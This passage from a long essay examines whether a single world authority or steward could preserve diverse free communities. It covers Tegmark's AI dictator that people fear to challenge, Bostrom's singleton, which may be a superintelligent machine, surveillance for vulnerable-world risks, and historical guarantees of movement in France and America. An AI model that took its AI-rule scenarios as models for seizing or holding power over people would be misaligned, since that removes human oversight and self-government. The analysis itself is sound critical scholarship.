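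The sectors also differ from the communities Nozick and Alexander had in mind. The AI designed the sectors, and although residents have a long list to choose from, Tegmark describes no procedure by which they could found a new one or change their sector's rules. In Alexander's Archipelago, teachers end every lesson by promising a ship to any group that can gather enough support for a new colony.

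This may explain why some residents are unhappy despite their comfort. They wish humans had more say over their society and future. Some want more children than the AI allows, some scientists resent the ban on building their own superintelligence, and many people are outraged by what goes on in other sectors. Tegmark says those who want more freedom keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. He also says most people view the dictatorship as a good thing, but widespread approval is weak evidence of how people feel when critics are afraid to speak. The AI might have a more accurate picture, since it watches everyone, but residents would have trouble finding out how many others shared their doubts.

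Over time, more people move to the sectors where the AI gives them nearly any experience they want. Many come to find their lives pleasant but meaningless. They can climb rocks or rediscover scientific results, but they know the AI already has the answers and would supply whatever they asked for. Moving to another sector does not help, because the AI has solved the problems there as well.

### How the communities could disappear

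The drift towards the pleasure sectors shows that a world of many communities could fail even if the steward never closed a gate. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, describes several such failures using two variables. *Cultural integrity* is how well a community preserves its way of life, by passing it on to children and newcomers. *Permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross the community's boundary. High and low values of each produce four outcomes:

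| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Enclosure: communities keep their cultures but seal themselves off, and nobody can leave | Meta-utopia: distinct communities last while people and ideas move between them |
| **Low integrity** | Collapse: communities lose their cultures, and isolation stops them from recovering | Takeover: one culture spreads until it has replaced the rest |

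Ramsahoye places today's world somewhere in the middle, with cultures competing for survival and influence. He thinks advanced AI could push it towards any of the corners.

One community could absorb the others without conquering them. Suppose 2 percent of the people in all other communities move to the most attractive one every year, and nobody moves back. Ignoring births and deaths, half of the people in the other communities will have left after about 34 years, and 87 percent after a century. A farming community that began with 5,000 people and needed 1,000 to survive would fail after about 80 years. The steward would have protected everyone's right to leave throughout, but the last thousand farmers would still lose the life they wanted, and later generations would have fewer places to choose from. Ramsahoye adds that ideas can spread in the same way without anyone moving, particularly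 if AI makes propaganda much more persuasive.

Communities could defend themselves by closing their borders and filtering what their members see. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one subsection of the article, calls the drawback the symmetry problem. The barriers that keep an invasive culture out can also trap a community's members and prevent them from learning that they might live differently, but removing the barriers exposes the community to takeover again. Aggarwal thinks any solution would depend on selective defences, and he leaves open whether these are possible.

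Alexander's Archipelago attempts a selective defence, in which a community may block outside broadcasts but may never stop its members from leaving. Ramsahoye's single measure of permeability hides this possibility because it combines the movement of ideas with the movement of people. The two are still connected, since people who have heard nothing good about other places are unlikely to ask to leave. UniGov's teachers are supposed to solve that problem, but a community that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to undermine what they taught.

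In the most extreme form of enclosure, a community uses AI to shape its members' values so that none of them wants to leave. Nozick excluded this from his thought experiment by forbidding people to design inhabitants who would wish to stay. If a steward's common rules banned only holding people against their will, the community would not be breaking them, because no member would want to leave. To prevent this, the steward would need a further rule about how parents and teachers may shape a child's desires, and that rule would interfere with family life much more than a weekly class would.

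Ramsahoye's remedies would also enlarge the steward's job. He wants a democratic world federation to guarantee movement and contain cultures that try to expand, perhaps with a parliament of AI representatives to speak for each culture. He prefers voluntary cooperation, but writes that if defences against persuasion prove too weak, the system may have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. Someone would then have to distinguish expansionist cultures from popular ones, which could be hard because missionaries, film studios and the pleasure sector can all win people over without force.

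He also worries about the opposite failure, in which good and bad communities coexist forever and nobody makes moral progress. To avoid this, he favours a process of reflection that would gradually narrow the set of communities to the most morally advanced. If people did this by persuading one another and moving, it would be Nozick's filter. If the steward did it, it could remove a community it considered backward, even though the members had always been free to leave and had chosen to stay.

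## Bostrom's singleton with many societies inside it

Nozick, Alexander and Tegmark each describe one particular authority, while Bostrom's term "singleton" covers any authority that is strong enough, however it behaves. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

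Bostrom's definition requires only that a singleton have no rivals. A singleton could defend a thousand communities and everybody's freedom to move between them, or it could abolish them all. A government of the whole earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Alexander's UniGov doesn't qualify either, because there is a world outside its islands, but Yudkowsky's Sysop and Tegmark's dictator do.

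Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton may even lack a central office. He imagines a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, the rest gain by joining, until the code governs the whole world. Such a world would have no steward's office to seize, but a dissenter would face the same code wherever she went, and its followers would deny her the preferential treatment they give one another.

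### Variety under a single authority

Bostrom has always thought that people could differ from one another under a singleton. In a November 1998 email, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he wrote that a singleton could have one mind or contain many independent ones, and that its goal might be to let people pursue their own goals without coercion. In the later paper he writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". Like a liberal democracy, it could contain many people with conflicting aims, and they or their representatives could decide what it does.

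A superintelligent machine might go further and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, making itself almost impossible to notice in daily life. Some singletons would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers, but Bostrom warns against assuming that all would. He adds that a machine might increase the diversity within its domain if that helped it achieve its goals.

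In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin argues that a world authority would have to trample some of the world's diversity to impose common policies, since otherwise there would be no point in creating it. But an authority that only prevented wars would need a common policy on war and could leave marriage, property and worship to the communities. Whether it could stop there depends on what else threatens the peace or the authority itself.

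An enforcer that people never encounter gives them little to complain about from day to day, but also little chance of finding out if its aims have changed.

### Five protections against a bad government

Bostrom shares Somin's worry that everyone would suffer under a bad world authority, and he lists the protections people would lose. When a single country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology and scientific progress may reach it from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom says that none of these protections would work in a bad singleton. He adds, in brackets, that a good singleton might maintain "an internal ecology of different societies" to reduce the danger.

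An internal variety of societies brings back most of the protections when a community fails, but very little when the steward does:

| Protection | If one community fails | If the steward fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals overtake it | Other communities attract its members and trade | No other steward exists |
| Outsiders intervene | The steward can step in | The steward can stop any community that tries |
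| People emigrate | They move to another community | Every destination has the same steward |
| Ideas and technology arrive | They come from other communities | Communities still invent things, but the steward can control what spreads |
| Better societies set an example | Members can copy their neighbours | People can see better communities but no better steward |

Suppose the elders of one farming community store their grain so badly that half of it rots. Their neighbours have full barns, so members can work out what is wrong, copy the neighbours or move in with them. Now suppose instead that the steward takes half of every community's grain and wastes it, so that members have no unaffected neighbours to learn from or join.

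1. Every community loses the same share, so no neighbour's barn shows what life would be like without the levy.
2. A family that moves pays the levy in its new home, so the steward loses nothing.
3. A community that refuses to pay is resisting the steward's control of taxation, and a singleton has the power to overcome that resistance.
4. Communities that join forces to end the levy threaten the steward's supremacy, and a singleton can prevent such threats too.

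The variety of societies may survive all of this. There could be a thousand different ways of living on half a harvest.

The steward could break this chain at the first step by exempting a few communities from the levy to see how they fared, much as Nozick suggested trying different frameworks in different parts of a country. A steward that was wasting the grain through ignorance would want that comparison and might end the levy after seeing the results, but one that wanted the grain for itself would not run the trial. An internal ecology therefore protects usefully against a steward's mistakes but only weakly against its bad intentions.

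A good steward might still establish many communities in case it later became corrupt. If it did, the communities would have their own leaders, some practice in governing themselves and memories of better treatment. This would make them harder to subdue than a population that had never organised anything. But the steward would control how territory was divided, so it could break up a troublesome community or settle strangers among its members.

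### Why rulers need to look abroad

Caplan (Econlib, 2005) explains more exactly how foreign examples undermine a tyranny. He argues that totalitarian regimes depend on finding successors who share their founders' zeal. A regime with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn can demoralise them. The Soviet Union killed far fewer people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its controls after Mao.

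A free and prosperous community inside a singleton might impress the steward's future officials in the same way, but the steward would not have to let them see it. Because a singleton has no rivals, it could isolate its officials without the risk of falling behind that a country takes when it isolates its leaders.

In a comment on Caplan's post, Herb Kahler argued that would-be despots often justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and that a world government would lack that excuse. But despots also use enemies at home, and a singleton that watches constantly for internal threats could always claim to have found one.

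Caplan puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 percent, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower because even a long-lasting tyranny would probably end eventually. It also thinks that more global unity might help prevent other catastrophes, and it is unsure how to weigh the two risks.

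### Competition that punishes the good life

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a future in which competition destroys what people value, whereas competition between governments has so far looked like a protection. Bostrom imagines "uploads", human minds running as software, who could save effort by hiring specialised programs to do arithmetic, speak for them and eventually make their decisions. Uploads who kept doing these things themselves would be less efficient and lose out. The result might be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, everyone is conscious but only works, because music, friendship and games no longer help anyone to compete.

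Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interest in such things. A country could protect them by taxing their more efficient competitors, but this would slow its growth. If two countries start at equal size, and the first grows by 2 percent a year because it protects leisure while the second grows by 3 percent because it doesn't, the second economy will be about 2.7 times as large after a century and about 130 times as large after five centuries. The first country may lose its independence, or may abandon leisure early because it foresees that loss.

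A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can protect a less productive way of life indefinitely. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in this way. Yarvin wanted many sovereigns because competition would put bad governments at a disadvantage. Bostrom would reply that competition does the same to anything unproductive, which may include much of what makes life worth living.

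The argument depends on an uncertain premise. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution won't take this course. If conscious minds that enjoy themselves also turn out to be the best workers, this case for a singleton disappears.

### A community that outgrows its permission

To be stable, a singleton must have no outside rivals and, Bostrom writes, must also regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise from within. It might tax eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents differently, limit what some of them may own, or ban the creation of the most dangerous kinds. Many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless or useful, and Bostrom would restrict only those that threaten to take over the resources on which eudaemonic agents depend. A singleton could allow experiments freely, because it could intervene later if one turned out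 badly.

One community might consist of 1,000 uploads who love work, never rest, copy themselves as often as they can, and do everyone else's accounts very cheaply. The steward would have no reason to object, and people in other communities would be glad to have them.

Bostrom expects that a population of uploads could double within days. If this community doubles every ten days, it has about 8 million members after 130 days, about a thousandth of the human population. After 230 days it has more than 8 billion and outnumbers humanity. The copies need computers to run on, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that people can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it, so the work that made the community welcome would also fund its growth.

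Growth on this scale could ruin the other communities without any violence. If the steward guaranteed everyone a minimum income, the cost would soon bankrupt it. If it divided a fixed fund equally, each human's share would halve by the time the uploads were as numerous as humans. If it were a democracy, the uploads would soon have a majority and could rewrite the constitution.

Human communities can also grow quickly, but a steward would have much more warning. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, whose women had nine children on average. If 1,000 people kept up that rate, and every child survived and stayed, they would need nearly eleven generations, or about three hundred years, to reach 8 billion. A steward could watch such a community for a century before deciding whether it was a problem. With the uploads it would have a few months, and it would have to act on a prediction,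 because if it waited until they had done some harm, they might be too powerful to stop.

Suppose the steward bans further copying on day 130. The uploads have attacked nobody and held nobody captive. Each may still leave for any community that will accept them, but the ban applies everywhere, so none can find a place that allows their way of life.

This particular ban seems reasonable, since a community that takes everyone else's resources leaves the others no room to live differently. Yudkowsky's Sysop would limit copying for much the same reason. But preventing every challenge to the constitution is a much broader aim than preventing harm to other communities. For example, a community of ordinary people might publish pamphlets arguing that the steward should give way to independent states. They would not harm their neighbours, but they would end the singleton if they persuaded enough people.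 A constitution could protect their right to argue, and perhaps provide for its own repeal, but then the singleton would be less stable than Bostrom's argument requires.

The same stability would defeat the last protection on his list, which is that a better society can inspire people under a bad government to reform or overthrow it. A singleton that could prevent every internal challenge could prevent that one too.

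Leaving the planet might not help either. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a singleton could enforce its laws over cosmic distances by giving every coloniser it sends out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and requiring them to pass that desire on to their descendants. The singleton could postpone colonisation until it knew how to do this. The colonisers would be far from the steward but would still want to obey it, much like the contented slaves whom Nozick's thought experiment excluded.

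### Monitoring that no community can refuse

Bostrom later described a danger that would restrict communities even more. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and making states cooperate. He regards this as unproven but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

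If a technology of this kind appeared, threats of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would use it whatever happened to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. Among 8 billion people, that would be over 8,000. If communities containing 1 percent of the world's population were exempt from monitoring, they would have about 80 such people. A guaranteed right to move would raise that number, because anyone planning a massacre could move to an exempt community.

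Bostrom concludes that it would be unacceptable for any state to refuse the necessary surveillance, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy. The same argument would apply to every community under a steward. In his most intrusive illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. A religious community that had rejected modern technology for two centuries would have to wear the devices or let the steward install sensors in its houses and barns.

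He suggests ways to limit abuse of such a system, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before it could operate and letting officials see only the information they need. He leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work in practice. He also grants that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that his internal ecology of societies was supposed to provide, and that could reveal a better way to live.

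### Whether anyone should build it

Bostrom thinks Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. Part of his evidence is that, over history, people have organised on larger scales, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. Better surveillance and AI could continue the trend, though he notes that cryptography might work against it. He does not present this prediction as a recommendation. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he calls what policies people should promote now "a separate question" and warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but Bostrom expressly declines to judge whether it outweighs the objections.

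Others think the reason itself is weaker than it looks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. In his Cato Institute essay, Somin argues that a few large powers can solve most global problems by agreement. He points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced the pollution destroying the ozone layer. Such agreements work when a few holdouts do little harm, as with greenhouse gases, most of which come from a handful of large economies. They would not work against a weapon that anyone could make at home, because one holdout might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

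Even if that danger were real, it would not justify a singleton with many free communities inside it. Bostrom observes that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough to have one superpower dominant enough to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency. Such a power could prevent the catastrophe without holding elections, tolerating unusual communities or letting anyone move.

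## Two historical guarantees: the Edict of Nantes and movement between American states

No steward has yet governed the whole world, so there is no record of how one treated a promise of free movement. Smaller authorities have made comparable promises within their own borders, and two of them left good records. French kings guaranteed a Protestant minority the right to live and worship in their kingdom from 1598 to 1685. The United States has guaranteed movement between its states since the eighteenth century, though not to everyone.

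Neither case matches the proposals exactly. The French guarantee was mainly about religion, and movement mattered because Protestants could worship only in certain places. In both countries, people could sometimes escape a central authority that had turned against them. A world steward's subjects could not, so the two cases help show what they would lack.

### What Henry IV granted

Catholics and Protestants in France fought eight civil wars between 1562 and 1598. Henry IV, a Protestant who had converted to Catholicism, ended the last of them with the Edict of Nantes. The text in Musée protestant's *Édit de Nantes* (2014) allowed the Protestants, known as Huguenots, to live anywhere in the kingdom, and barred anyone from questioning them about their religion or forcing them to act against their consciences. It also opened public offices, schools and hospitals to them, and forbade anyone to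 take their children away for Catholic baptism.

He restricted public worship much more. Huguenots could hold services where they had regularly done so in 1596 or the first eight months of 1597, in some further places in each district, and in the houses of certain Protestant nobles, but not in Paris or within five leagues of it. A Huguenot in a town where services were banned could keep his beliefs, but had to travel or move to attend a service.

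Henry called the edict "perpetual and irrevocable" and made governors, judges and mayors swear to uphold it. In French law, "irrevocable" meant only that a king would need another edict, registered by the courts, to undo it. Henry annulled all earlier edicts on the subject, including those of previous kings, in the same article that declared his own inviolable, and his successors could annul his in the same way.

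The Huguenots also wanted fortified towns. In a separate warrant, reprinted in Henri IV's *Édit de Nantes*, the king let them keep the garrisoned towns and castles they already held, under his authority, for another eight years, and promised 180,000 écus a year for the soldiers. They had about 150 places of refuge, including La Rochelle and Montauban, according to Musée protestant's *Protestant Strongholds*. But the warrant was less formal than the edict, and the Huguenots had agreed to trust in the king's "word and goodness" rather than press for anything stronger. The religious promises were meant to be permanent, but the military protection for them was due to expire after eight years.

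### Losing the fortresses

The guarantee began to weaken under Henry, the king who gave it. *Epilogue* (Holt, 2012) reports that he halved the garrison subsidy when he renewed the warrant, although his payments were already far behind. By 1610 the subsidy had fallen to 50,000 écus, less than a third of the original sum, according to *Some Aspects of Early Bourbon Policy Toward the Huguenots* (Rothrock, 1960). The high court in Paris also resisted registering the edict for ten months, and the one in Rouen registered it without restrictions only in 1609. Judges delayed setting up the mixed courts, in which Protestant and Catholic magistrates were supposed to sit together and enforce the rest of the settlement.

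A Catholic assassin killed Henry in 1610. Ten years later his son, Louis XIII, marched troops into the Protestant region of Béarn and restored Catholic worship there. Musée protestant's *The last religious wars (1621-1629)* recounts what followed. A Protestant assembly at La Rochelle raised taxes and soldiers and asked the king of England for protection. Louis failed to take Montauban in 1621 and Montpellier in 1622, then negotiated a peace that left the Huguenots with two fortified towns. In 1627 Louis's minister Richelieu besieged La Rochelle. English fleets came to relieve the city but withdrew. When it surrendered, starving, in October 1628, only about 5,000 of its inhabitants were still alive.

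The Peace of Alès in 1629 let the Huguenots keep worshipping but took away their fortresses and political assemblies. From then on, their rights depended on the king's goodwill, because he could revoke them in practice as well as in law.

The fortresses helped the Huguenots get the settlement, and the walls of Montauban and Montpellier led Louis to negotiate. But the fortresses also gave him a reason to attack. The Huguenots had their own army and negotiated with his enemies, and one duke minted his own coins. Most rulers would have tried to disarm them, including some who had no objection to Protestant worship.

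Worship also outlasted the fortresses by 56 years, so something else must have been protecting it. Louis XIV's foreign wars are one likely answer. Van der Linden (2022), in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, argues that forced conversions during those wars would have risked opening a second front at home. War seems to have restrained the king, as Kant would have expected, but for the simpler reason that his army was elsewhere, rather than because he needed wealth.

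### Keeping the edict while emptying it

Louis XIV took personal control of the government in 1661. In memoirs for his son, he wrote that he would honour what the Huguenots had already obtained, grant them nothing more, and apply the edict "within the narrowest limits that justice and propriety would permit".

Musée protestant's *Legal harassment (1661-1685)* describes how the crown weakened the Edict of Nantes by reading it narrowly. Royal inspectors asked each Protestant congregation to prove that its church had existed in 1596 or 1597, and closed the church if it could not. Over five years they closed more than 250 of about 700 churches. The crown also barred Protestants from most guilds and from one profession after another. In 1681 it declared that children could validly convert to Catholicism from the age of seven, which let officials take them from their parents. Some Catholic lawyers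 justified the narrow reading by pointing out that the Huguenots had obtained the edict by force in wartime.

The crown issued 75 restrictive decrees between 1661 and 1678, about four a year. After Louis made peace with the Dutch in 1678, it issued another hundred in seven years, about fourteen a year. From 1681, officials also lodged soldiers in Huguenot homes until the families gave up their religion. By October 1685 only about twenty Protestant churches were still active, according to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Fontainebleau*.

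Louis then revoked the Edict of Nantes with a new edict, published by the Hanover Historical Texts Project as *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*. He called this edict "perpetual and irrevocable" too, and he reasoned in it that most Huguenots had become Catholics, so the old one no longer served any purpose.

Historians disagree about whether this was inevitable. Holt and others think French kings always meant the Edict of Nantes only to keep the peace until the Protestants rejoined the Catholic Church. Van der Linden gives more weight to local hatreds. Catholics and Protestants had raised their children on stories of the other side's massacres, and by the 1660s people on both sides were demanding retribution for crimes committed before they were born. If he is right, the communities that a guarantee is meant to keep apart can press the authority to break it.

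### The locked border and the people who crossed it

Louis ordered Protestant pastors, the people most likely to organise resistance, to convert or leave France within a fortnight. He forbade all other Protestants to leave, and men caught trying would go to the galleys and women to prison. Huguenots could stay in their homes if they did not practise their religion, but they could not lawfully worship anywhere in the kingdom. Even then, his war minister privately told an official to lodge more soldiers with anyone who relied on the clause allowing them to stay.

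Many still escaped, although eight navy ships patrolled the Normandy coast and guards searched every vessel going down the Seine below Rouen. Smugglers, sympathetic innkeepers and the Dutch and Prussian embassies helped the refugees, and in 1687 as many as 350 a day reached Geneva, according to Musée protestant's *Emigration*. That year the crown introduced the death penalty for smugglers.

Estimates of how many left have narrowed, though historians still disagree about how many Protestants there were to begin with:

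| Source | Protestants in France | Left | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Linden | 730,000 | 150,000 by 1700 | 580,000 |
| Musée protestant's *The Huguenot Refuge* | 800,000 | 160,000–200,000 | 600,000–640,000 |
| *Background of the Huguenot Migration* | 900,000 | 150,000–200,000 | 700,000–750,000 |

On any of these figures, at least three-quarters of them stayed, even though well-disposed countries lay just across the border.

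Huguenots who got out of France could sometimes bargain over the terms on which they settled elsewhere. *Background of the Huguenot Migration* describes their representatives meeting the envoys of German princes in Frankfurt and comparing offers from all over Europe. Brandenburg-Prussia offered them tax exemptions, help with building houses, and their own courts. This resembles the bidding for members in Nozick's model, except that the bidders were sovereigns and the king of France had no authority over them. Many refugees still lived on charity or low wages, and some went home.

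The refuges also helped people who had stayed. Exiled pastors printed sermons for smugglers to carry back into France, and some returned in secret to preach and baptise.

But the departures did not make Louis restore the guarantee. In his 1689 *Mémoire pour le rappel des huguenots*, the military engineer Vauban put the departures at 80,000 to 100,000 and the loss of cash at more than 30 million livres. He warned that continued severity would lose the king more subjects and add to his enemies. Louis offered to give returning exiles their property back, but not to let them practise their religion. He could refuse without serious harm because, as van der Linden explains, Catholics soon took over the exiles' trades, and war and taxes drained his finances far more than emigration did. One study, summarised on an LSE blog, suggests that living conditions may have improved for a while in places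 that lost many Huguenots, though education may have spread more slowly there.

Foreign armies also failed to restore Protestant worship in France. The revocation helped William III of England and the Netherlands build an alliance against Louis XIV, but after nine years of war Louis made peace in 1697 without conceding it. The refuges saved the people who reached them and helped keep a secret church alive, but France did not restore freedom of worship until 1789, during the Revolution.

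### A right the American Constitution does not mention

The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, promised the people of each state "free ingress and regress" to every other state. The Constitution of 1787 dropped that phrase but kept a promise that citizens of one state would have the privileges and immunities of citizens in the others. Judges have since based a right to travel on that promise, the nature of the Union, Congress's power over trade between states, and the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868.

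Nevada tested the right in 1865 by charging a dollar for everyone who left the state by rail, stagecoach or other hired transport. A stagecoach agent named Crandall refused to pay, and the Supreme Court ruled for him in *Crandall v. Nevada* (1868). Justice Samuel Miller argued that citizens must be able to reach the capital, the ports and the courts, and that a state that could charge a passenger one dollar could charge a thousand. He added that the government also needed free passage. During the Civil War it had moved most of its troops by rail, often through hostile states, and if Tennessee could have taxed the passengers as it pleased, the Treasury could never have paid.

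*Edwards v. California* (1941) concerned the right to enter a state. Fred Edwards had driven to Texas to fetch his wife's unemployed brother, and a California court convicted him of bringing a poor person into the state. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. Justice James Byrnes relied on Congress's power over trade between states. Four other justices would have relied on the rights of citizenship, and one of them thought a person's right to move deserved more protection than the movement of cattle or coal. Byrnes noted that the people the law kept out could not put political pressure on California's legislature, because they lived elsewhere. People shut out of a community have no say in its laws, so a higher authority has to protect them.

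*Saenz v. Roe* (1999) went further. California had limited new residents, for their first year, to the welfare they would have received in the state they came from. A family of three from Louisiana would have got $190 a month instead of $641. Congress had expressly allowed states to do this, but the Court struck the rule down by seven votes to two, holding that Congress cannot authorise a state to violate the Fourteenth Amendment. It described a right with three parts: to enter and leave a state, to be treated as a welcome visitor while there, and, for anyone who settles, to be treated like every other citizen of the state.

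This is a stronger right than most of the proposals offer. Under Nozick's framework, the trading city could refuse to admit the woman from the farming community. An American state must let a citizen settle and then treat her as it treats everyone else, although nobody has to pay her fare.

Each of these rulings protected people against a state. In that respect the federal authority acted as a good steward should, by letting people move between communities. *Saenz* also restrained Congress, but only over a welfare rule that mattered little to federal power. The Court protected movement less well when the federal government badly wanted to stop it. Less than three months after *Edwards*, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that the army used to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The army first encouraged them to move inland on their own, then forbade them to leave, and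 then sent them to camps. The government confined about 120,000 people, most of them citizens. In December 1944 the Court upheld the exclusion in *Korematsu v. United States*. On the same day it ruled that the government could not keep detaining a citizen whose loyalty it accepted, but by then many families had been in the camps for more than two years.

### The Fugitive Slave Act and the road to Canada

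The section of the Constitution that promised citizens equal privileges in every state also required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. In 1793 Congress passed a law to enforce this requirement, and some northern states obstructed it. After the Supreme Court said in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) that state officials did not have to help enforce the law, several states forbade their officials to help.

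Southern politicians then demanded federal enforcement, and Congress supplied it in the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850:

- Special federal commissioners decided each case without a jury.
- The person whom a slaveholder claimed could not testify.
- A commissioner earned ten dollars for sending someone into slavery and five for letting them go, supposedly because sending them back took more paperwork.
- Federal marshals could order bystanders to help with a capture.
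- Anyone who hid a fugitive could go to prison for six months and pay a fine of $1,000.

In *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988), the historian James McPherson counts 332 people whom the authorities sent back during the 1850s and 11 whom they declared free. Far more people who had lived safely in Boston or Philadelphia now had to fear capture. Under the earlier law, reaching a state that opposed slavery had given them some protection. Now the federal government would seize them in any state, so moving between states no longer protected them.

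States still had some power to resist. Wisconsin's supreme court freed Sherman Booth, an editor accused of helping a fugitive to escape, and declared the Act unconstitutional, but the United States Supreme Court overruled it in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859). Free Black Americans were often unwelcome in northern states as well, and Indiana and Illinois barred them from moving in. In *Dred Scott* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney argued that Black people could not be citizens, partly because citizenship would let them enter any state whenever they pleased. Eleven years later, Miller supported the right to travel in *Crandall* by quoting a statement of it that Taney had written in a case before *Dred Scott*.

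Canada was beyond the commissioners' reach. Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and Canadian authorities generally refused to return people whose only offence was escaping. But in 1860 a Toronto court ruled that Canada should send John Anderson back to stand trial for killing a man who had tried to capture him in Missouri. Another court freed him on a technicality.

The historian Michael Wayne used the 1861 census to estimate that about 23,000 Black people lived in what is now Ontario, many of them born free. Contemporaries had put the number of Black Americans who had settled in Canada as high as 40,000. Nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States at the time, and the 1860 census recorded only about 800 escapes in a year, or one for every 5,000 enslaved people. Canada mattered enormously to those who reached it, and abolitionists used their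 testimony effectively, but slaveholders could sustain that rate of escape indefinitely.

When eleven southern states tried to secede, largely to protect slavery, the federal government fought a war to keep them in the Union, and by doing so ended slavery. This is one of the better historical arguments for a strong steward. External exit for a community can trap the people inside it, because an enclave that could leave the steward's reach could take its prisoners along.

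### Six million departures

During the Great Migration, from about 1910 to 1970, some six million Black Americans left the South for cities in the North and West. The share of Black Americans living in the South fell from nearly nine in ten to just over half. For most of those years, southern states kept Black citizens from voting, so leaving was the main form of pressure they had.

Southern employers and officials tried to stop them. Georgia taxed recruiters for out-of-state employers $500 for each county they worked in. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1900, reasoning that it fell on the recruiter and only incidentally affected anyone's freedom to move. In 1916 the city of Macon set its fee for recruiters at $25,000 and required references from ten ministers, ten manufacturers and twenty-five businessmen. Police in some towns pulled migrants off trains. Elsewhere officials confiscated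 the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper that printed advice on how to leave. These measures restricted the information and transport that Nozick took for granted in his thought experiment.

Some laws used labour contracts to restrict movement. Many states made it a crime to lure away a worker who was under contract. The economist Suresh Naidu, in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (2010), estimated that raising the fine by 10 percent made Black sharecroppers about 12 percent less likely to move. Other laws punished workers who took an advance on their wages and then quit. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's version in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), under the constitutional ban on forced labour. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a worker's defence against bad pay and treatment is the right to change employers, and that an employer who can compel people to stay has no incentive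 to treat them better. Nozick would have let people sign away their right to leave, but Jackson thought that employers who could compel some workers to stay would worsen conditions for others too.

*Segregated Schools and the Mobility Hypothesis* (Robert Margo, 1991) examines whether the departures helped people who stayed. White-run school boards in the South spent much less on Black children than on white children, but they spent something even where Black parents had no vote. Margo argued that this was because landowners needed Black workers, who might leave for a county with better schools.

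Some invented figures show how far this pressure could go. Suppose each Black family brings a county's landowners $50 a year, and a school costing $1,000 a year would persuade 30 families to stay. Those families would bring in $1,500, which is $500 more than the school costs. A better school, costing $2,000, would keep 35 families and bring in $1,750, less than its cost. So the county builds the poor school, however much it spends on white children. If a machine then cuts the income from each family to $20, the 30 families bring in $600, and the county has no financial reason to build either school.

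Exit may have kept Black schools open, but it did not make up for Black southerners' loss of the vote. According to Margo's figures, Alabama spent about as much per Black pupil as per white pupil in 1890, but only about a third as much in 1910, after it had disenfranchised Black parents. Those parents could still leave throughout the twenty years. Other things changed too, but Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) supports disenfranchisement as a cause. He compared neighbouring counties on either side of state lines and found that voting restrictions cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent, with no clear effect on white schools.

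The machine in the invented example also had real counterparts. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), Richard Hornbeck and Naidu studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, which drove many Black families permanently out of the flooded counties. Landowners there responded to the loss of cheap labour by using more machinery than landowners in similar counties nearby, which reduced their need for labour.

The migrants had more influence on the national government than on the landowners they had left, because they could vote in the North. Alvaro Calderon, Vasiliki Fouka and Marco Tabellini, in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences* (2023), found that places outside the South that received more Black migrants between 1940 and 1970 became more supportive of civil rights, and so did their members of Congress. Congress outlawed segregation in public places in 1964 and protected Black voters in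 the South in 1965. Moving gave the migrants a voice they had lacked in the South, an effect that Hirschman's simple contrast between exit and voice leaves out. Moving could not have that effect under an AI steward that nobody elects.

The destinations changed too. Ellora Derenoncourt found in *Can You Move to Opportunity?* (2022) that northern cities that received more migrants later became worse places for Black children to rise out of poverty, as white families moved away and segregation grew. A right to move does not guarantee that the destination will stay as attractive as it was when people set out.

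### Who had a stake in the promise

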